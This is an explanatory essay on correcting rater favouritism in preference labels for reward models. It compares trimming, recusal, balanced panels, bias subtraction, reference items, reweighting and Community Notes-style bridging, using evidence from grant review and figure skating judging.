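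An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the design in more detail. The study covers almost 100,000 applications and treats a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse favouritism with merit. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

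Li measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the proposed topic soon after the review. This worked even for rejected applications, because scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees with related members also distinguished strong applications from weak ones more accurately.

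The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Li's measure of quality, citations, is imperfect because scientists who favour their own field as reviewers may also cite it more. Even so, the study is good evidence that removing people with a connection can make decisions worse.

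A simple calculation shows when this would happen on a panel of raters. Suppose four raters have no tie to a response and their scores have independent noise with standard deviation σ. A fifth rater has a tie, which adds a bias b but halves the noise. The expected squared error of the panel's plain mean is:

with the fifth rater: 0.17σ² + 0.04b²

without the fifth rater: 0.25σ²

Including the fifth rater is better if b is less than about 1.4σ, which was near the 95th percentile of premiums among figure skating judges. If raters of chatbot responses were similar, and those with a tie were twice as precise, excluding a rater with a tie would nearly always make a single panel's result worse.

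The argument is weaker for a reward model, which learns from many panels. Across 100 similar responses, the break-even bias falls to 0.14σ. If the raters without a tie are merely less precise, a developer can make up for losing the fifth rater by collecting more labels.

More labels don't help if the remaining raters all miss the same thing, because they then share a bias. For example, if hearing raters don't recognise a joke's punchline as an old insult, trimming removes the score of the one deaf rater who could have corrected them.

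## What can reduce a bias that trimming leaves in place?

Trimming uses only one panel's scores, so it can't distinguish a partisan from an expert or reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. Other remedies add information, such as which groups the raters belong to, which answers are correct, or how the same raters judged other items, and the biases they can reduce depend mostly on which information they add.

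### Choosing who judges what

The simplest remedy is not to assign raters responses about their own group. In figure skating, Liu and Shen recommend keeping the leading skaters' federations off the judging panel if feasible. The ISU already has such a rule for the Olympic technical panel, which identifies each jump and sets its base value. Nobody may serve on that panel if skaters from their own federation are likely to finish in the top five.

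To apply recusal to preference data, a developer would need to know each rater's groups and which responses are tied to them. A language model could tag the responses cheaply. Unlike trimming, recusal works equally well on mild and extreme bias, and on single votes and graded scores.

Recusal must also cover raters from rival groups, since skating judges also mark down their compatriots' competitors. If one response is in favour of French cooking and the other is in favour of Italian, excluding only the French raters leaves the Italian raters, and the label may end up more biased than before.

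Recusal also misses people who influence every rater at once. Liu and Shen estimate that a technical controller from the skater's own country raises total scores by 0.37% of the scale. A judge from the skater's country raises their own score by five times as much, but this adds only about 0.2% to the average of nine judges. In a labelling project, the person who writes the rating guidelines may have a similar influence.

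The alternative is to put equal numbers of raters from rival groups on the panel. If a French rater and an Italian rater each always favour their own cuisine, and do so equally strongly, their votes cancel. Trimming also works well on a balanced panel. For example, if five raters give preference strengths of -3, -1, -1, 1 and 3, and the two extreme ratings come from opposing partisans, the Olympic mean drops both and averages the other three.

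Having equal numbers of judges from each side may not be enough. In simulated panels for the 2026 Olympic ice dance, the French couple led the rhythm dance on 42% of panels with both the French and the American judge, and on 24% of panels with neither. The French judge had put the French couple 5.74 points ahead in that segment. The American judge had not marked that segment, so the simulation assigned a typical American premium, which was probably too small to offset the French judge's marks.

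Balancing a panel can also make raters favour their own group more. Between 2018 and 2022, skating judges gave compatriots a larger premium in the second half of a competition when close rivals who had yet to skate had judges from their own countries on the panel. The premium rose by 0.42% of the scale if all those rivals did. Liu and Shen found no such effect in later seasons, and raters who can't see who else is on the panel can't react to its makeup.

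Either form of assignment needs enough suitable raters. If 80% of a pool is American, recusal leaves the other 20% to judge every response that flatters the US. Hardly anyone is an outsider on gender, so balancing the raters is the only option there. Recusal can also remove the raters who know most about a topic, as the NIH study found with grant reviewers.

### Estimating favouritism and subtracting it

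A developer who already has the labels can't reassign the raters, but may be able to estimate their bias. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this, GroupAnno, in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*. They began with Wikipedia comments, each labelled as toxic or not by about ten people. Native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments as toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8%.

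GroupAnno describes each rater with two numbers. Sensitivity is the chance that the rater calls a toxic comment toxic, and specificity is the chance that the rater calls a harmless comment harmless. The model expects each number to be near an average for the rater's groups:

rater's expected sensitivity = overall average + effect of each of the rater's groups + personal deviation

Nobody knows the true labels, so the method alternates between guessing them and estimating the raters:

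1. Start with the share of raters who called each comment toxic.
2. Estimate the group effects and personal deviations that best explain the labels, and train a text classifier at the same time.
3. Recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic, then repeat from step 2.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

probability of toxic = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Here p is the classifier's estimate, a is the chance of seeing these labels if the comment is toxic, and b is the chance of seeing them if it is harmless. Suppose p is 50%. A strict rater with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.6 says "harmless", and a lenient rater with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.95 says "toxic". Then a is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, b is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the probability that the comment is toxic rises to 67%. If the raters swap labels, it is 49%, because a "toxic" label from the lenient rater is stronger evidence than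 one from the strict rater.

In simulations with 40 raters, the estimated group sensitivities and specificities were all within 0.06 of the true values. GroupAnno recovered about 92.5% of the true labels, while majority voting recovered 72% to 75%. But an older method that models individual raters and ignores their groups recovered 91% to 92%. On the Wikipedia comments, the group terms added less than one percentage point to the classifier's accuracy.

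The group terms in GroupAnno measure strictness, not favouritism, because they depend on the rater's group and the true label but not on whom the comment is about. A group that is strict about insults to itself and relaxed about insults to everyone else would appear to have average strictness.

A rating model can reduce the bias that trimming leaves in place if it includes a term for each combination of rater and target group. Sachdeva and Boudol include such terms in a model of hate-speech ratings, where each term adjusts a rater's severity for comments about a particular group. They fitted the model to AI raters and found that 82 of 126 such terms differed significantly from zero. Replacing people with AI raters therefore doesn't remove the need to check for this kind of bias.

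The basic calculation needs only four averages. Suppose group A's members and other raters both score responses about A and responses about neither group:

| | Responses about A | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in A | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Other raters | 6.6 | 6.0 |

As with the Catholic raters earlier, subtracting the members' general leniency from the gap leaves the favouritism:

favouritism = (7.9 − 6.6) − (6.5 − 6.0) = 0.8

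If members of A supply a fifth of the scores, responses about A average 6.86. Subtracting the members' leniency and favouritism lowers this average to 6.6.

But the table would look the same if every rater in both groups had overrated responses about A by a point, and the responses would then deserve 5.6. It would also look the same if members of A were fair and the other raters were prejudiced against A by 0.8 points, and the responses would then deserve 7.4. The fit recovers only the difference between the groups, not any bias they share or which group is right. Zitzewitz acknowledges the same limit in skating, where a judge's high mark for a compatriot may be unfair or may offset a bias among the other judges.

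The favouritism term is also hard to estimate precisely. With N independent scores in each of the four cells and noise with standard deviation σ, its standard error is 2σ/√N. A standard error of 0.1σ therefore requires 400 scores per cell, which is feasible for a whole pool but rarely for one rater.

A common compromise for individual raters is to pull each rater's estimate towards the pool's average, more strongly when the rater has less data. *PEBS* (2026) applies this technique, called empirical-Bayes shrinkage, to calibrating reward models when raters use the same scoring scale differently. Suppose favouritism averages 0.6σ in the pool with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, and one rater shows 1.4σ over ten in-group responses. That figure has a noise variance of about 0.1σ², so the weight on the rater's own record is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) = 71%, and the estimate becomes 1.17σ.

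A reward model could include the same correction for pairwise votes:

log-odds of choosing X over Y = r(X) − r(Y) + b × (rater's tie to X − rater's tie to Y)

Each rater's tie to the group is coded as 1 for members and 0 for outsiders. The developer fits b together with the scores and leaves it out when using the reward model. If two responses are equally good, the reward gap between them should be zero. When outsiders choose the in-group response 50% of the time and members choose it 73% of the time, b is 1.0 and the gap is zero, as it should be. If everyone also has a bias of 0.5 toward the in-group response, outsiders choose it 62% of the time and members 82%. The fitted b is still 1.0, so the shared 0.5 stays in the reward.

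All this requires personal information that raters may not want to give, such as religion or sexuality. The subtraction also treats any special knowledge members have about their own group as favouritism.

### Items with a known answer

To measure a bias that all the raters share, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from them. Labelling projects often use test questions to catch careless workers, and a developer could design similar questions to catch partisan ones.

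One way is to collect pairs in which experts have established that one response contains a factual error. In half of the pairs, the wrong response flatters the raters' country. In the other half, it flatters nobody but contains an error that is just as hard to spot. If raters choose the wrong response 45% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second, the bias in log-odds is:

ln(0.45 / 0.55) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = 0.65

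With 200 independent votes in each half, the standard error is about 0.21, so the result is clear enough to act on. The measured bias includes any bias that the whole pool shares, because the facts set the zero point. However, a bias measured on factual errors may not be equally strong in matters of taste, and experts may be expensive or have loyalties too.

When ratings depend on taste, a developer can compare ratings of texts that are identical except for the group they name. For example, one version of a poem might praise Canada and the other Australia. If raters are meant to be impartial, both versions should get the same average score. Different raters should see each version, because anyone who sees both will guess the purpose. Changing the group must not affect the text's accuracy, so the method suits jokes and compliments better than history.

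Researchers already use related methods, which rely heavily on AI models, to study political bias in chatbots. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) measures even-handedness with Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method, and generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts across 60 categories for its training experiment. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses balance as a training reward. Helpful responses get a larger reward the closer their tone is to a midpoint between left and right, and unhelpful responses get none. The trained model was more consistent than every frontier model in the comparison. However, an AI judge decides how close a response is to the midpoint, so the judge's own bias could affect the reward.

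Developers can also use swapped texts to test a finished reward model, without any raters, by comparing the model's scores for the two versions. This probably takes fewer resources than any other available check. It detects bias from both the base model and the labels, but doesn't show which of them the bias came from.

### Reweighting the pool

If the problem is that the raters don't resemble the model's users, a developer can give some labels more weight than others. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends four steps:

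1. Use social science research to find which characteristics affect who becomes a rater and how they rate.
2. Ask the raters about those characteristics, and get matching figures for the population from a census or a good survey.
3. Calculate weights that make the raters match the population.
4. Use the weights in training, for instance by copying the labels from underrepresented raters.

In one paper's experiments, classifiers of offensive language did worse when their training labels came from an unrepresentative pool. Reweighting made their predicted probabilities more accurate without any new labels. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

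In the earlier case, a group made up 80% of raters but 20% of users. Weighting each member's label by 0.25 and everyone else's by 4 lowers the in-group response's share from 64% to 46%, the share that users would give it.

The cost is precision. By a standard formula, the effective number of labels is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 labels from this pool it is:

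1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 308

Reweighting can't help with a group that has no raters, and it relies on the few raters from a small group being typical of it. It also isn't designed to remove favouritism that users share. A representative average doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose acceptable alternatives if they end by selecting a single target.

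### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, a principle called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which predicts each rating as:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

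The algorithm starts with a huge table of raters and notes, which is mostly empty because each rater rates at most a tiny share of the notes. It uses matrix factorisation to search for the leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint values that best reproduce the existing ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from patterns of agreement, without labels for who is on the left or right. It then ranks notes by helpfulness alone.

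Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, right-leaning raters have -1, and 80% of raters lean left. (For simplicity, leave out leniency and the overall average.)

| | Left raters' average | Right raters' average | Plain average | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Broadly liked note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

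The two notes have the same plain average. Bridging attributes half of the left's enthusiasm for the first note to its viewpoint, so it ranks the second note higher.

The example assumes that the neutral viewpoint is 0, halfway between the camps, but the ratings alone can't confirm this. If the algorithm placed it at 0.3, closer to the larger camp, the partisan note's helpfulness would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the larger camp would keep part of its advantage.

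In surveys by Wojcik and colleagues, people of different political affiliations found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by a supermajority vote. Twitter users were also less likely to share a post when they saw a note chosen by bridging below it.

Bridging needs many ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero. X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40 before it shows a note. If a note's ratings average 0.6 after adjustment for leniency and viewpoint, its helpfulness with k ratings is roughly:

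0.6 × k / (k + 9)

This reaches 0.40 only at 18 ratings. With five raters, as in a typical preference panel, it would be 0.21. A weaker penalty would raise that figure, but chance or a few coordinated raters could then sway the result more easily.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also limits the algorithm to a single viewpoint axis to avoid overfitting. If that axis captures left and right, a bias that both sides share in favour of their own country will count as helpfulness. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the algorithm gives every rater equal weight, including raters who pay no attention to quality.

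X combines bridging with outlier filtering. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a filter that excludes raters who consistently disagree with the algorithm's decisions. This could remove careless raters, but also people who are right about something that both groups miss.

Bridging has begun to influence how developers train language models. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training models to predict how different users would rate a note, then using the resulting helpfulness estimate as the reward. They warned that this might produce bland writing.

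*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that was in operation a year later. Its AI writer uses a version of the Grok language model with extra training on Community Notes data. A smaller model, trained to predict rating tags and final decisions, selects the best drafts. In June 2026 this writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful while using 22% of all ratings.

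That is good evidence that AI systems can learn to write notes that opposed camps accept. It is weaker evidence about favouritism in a general reward model, because the AI writer also drops or deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, and writing notes is a much narrower task than a chatbot's.

### Monitoring the raters

An organisation can try to make raters less biased instead of correcting their scores. Between 2016/17 and 2025/26, the compatriot premium in figure skating fell by 44% in total scores, 50% in marks for technical elements and 51% in marks for overall qualities such as composition. The ISU trimmed scores throughout, so trimming can't explain the fall.

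Most of the fall in the premium came in two steps. The premium in total scores was about 2.4% of the scale in the first two seasons, 1.9% to 2.0% in the next two, and 1.3% to 1.5% from 2021/22 onwards, excluding a pandemic season with only two competitions. The first drop followed the suspension of two judges over the 2018 Olympics and a new rule that reviewers must report suspected national bias at every competition. But the ISU also widened the marking scale for technical elements in the season of that drop, which could have changed the premium by itself.

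The second drop is more convincing because the scale did not change at the same time. Around then, the ISU suspended another judge and gave its reviewers a more specific test, which compares a judge's total for one skater with the totals for the skaters placed just above and below. Even so, the only evidence is that the drop coincided with these changes, and there is no comparison group.

Monitoring may also reduce only the behaviour that is monitored. In the second half of competitions, the premium averaged 1.75% of the scale in 2018–2022 and 1.39% in 2022–2026, while the penalty on rivals who skated before a judge's compatriot stayed at about 0.22%. Liu and Shen recommend that the ISU start monitoring these penalties too.

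An earlier reform offers similar evidence. After the 2002 scandal, the ISU stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, so that judges could secretly break vote-trading deals, and promised to monitor judges internally. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel then grew by about 20%. The increase was not statistically significant, but average panel size had also grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have diluted any one judge's influence. Zitzewitz argues that an internal monitor, unlike outside analysts, has no competition in finding bias and may be easier to influence.

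A developer could get some of this benefit without naming raters by releasing individual labels with a stable code for each rater, provided the demographic details were too general to identify anyone. Outsiders could then look for patterns. According to Zitzewitz, 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect a typical skating bias of 0.45 standard deviations. But testing every rater separately produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 impartial raters. Liu and Shen decline to rank individual judges partly because such tests are more likely to single out judges who have judged more often.

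Bias also depends on what the organisation penalises. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that Community Notes raters may receive negative feedback if they approve of a note that the algorithm later classifies as unhelpful. This encourages raters to guess how the algorithm will classify a note. A penalty based on the difference between the scores a rater gives their own group and the scores they give others would not punish honest dissent.

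### Where trimming fits in

Developers should usually trim last. Trimming before estimating favouritism deletes the highest in-group scores, so the estimate is too low. Trimming before reweighting may delete a small group's only score, which would have received a large weight.

Subtraction and trimming complement each other when done in the right order. In the earlier panel, four raters give 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5, and a fifth inflates an honest 7. The developer has estimated that the fifth rater's group adds one point on average.

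| | Fifth rater adds 1 point | Fifth rater adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 7.00 | 7.40 |
| Olympic mean | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Subtract 1, then plain mean | 6.80 | 7.20 |
| Subtract 1, then Olympic mean | 6.83 | 7.00 |

On an honest panel, the plain mean would be 6.80 and the Olympic mean 6.83. Subtracting the estimated bias removes the ordinary bias that trimming misses, and trimming limits the damage from a rater whose bias is much larger than estimated. With plain votes, it is best to skip trimming because it increases a partisan's influence on close pairs.

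The first priority is to record who gave each label, which groups each rater is willing to report, and which groups each response concerns. Without these records, the developer can't assign raters by group, estimate their favouritism or reweight them. A team that has them could run the following checks on its own data:

1. Count how many raters on each panel share a tie to the response. If there are often more than the rule can drop, use recusal or balanced panels before considering trimming.
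2. Calculate the four averages for each large group, and divide the favouritism by the typical spread of scores for one response. Below about one standard deviation, trimming a single partisan's score removes less than a tenth of the distortion.
3. List the scores that trimming would drop and the labels it would change. If a group supplies 10% of the scores but 30% of the dropped ones, read a sample to see whether its members are partisan or have noticed something.
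4. Run reference items to look for a bias that the whole pool shares.
5. Train one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, from the same base model, and compare their scores on swapped texts.

The last check matters because cleaner labels may not produce a better reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* leaves open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters helps. The comparison should also include accuracy on responses with no group content, in case the correction has removed useful judgements along with the favouritism.
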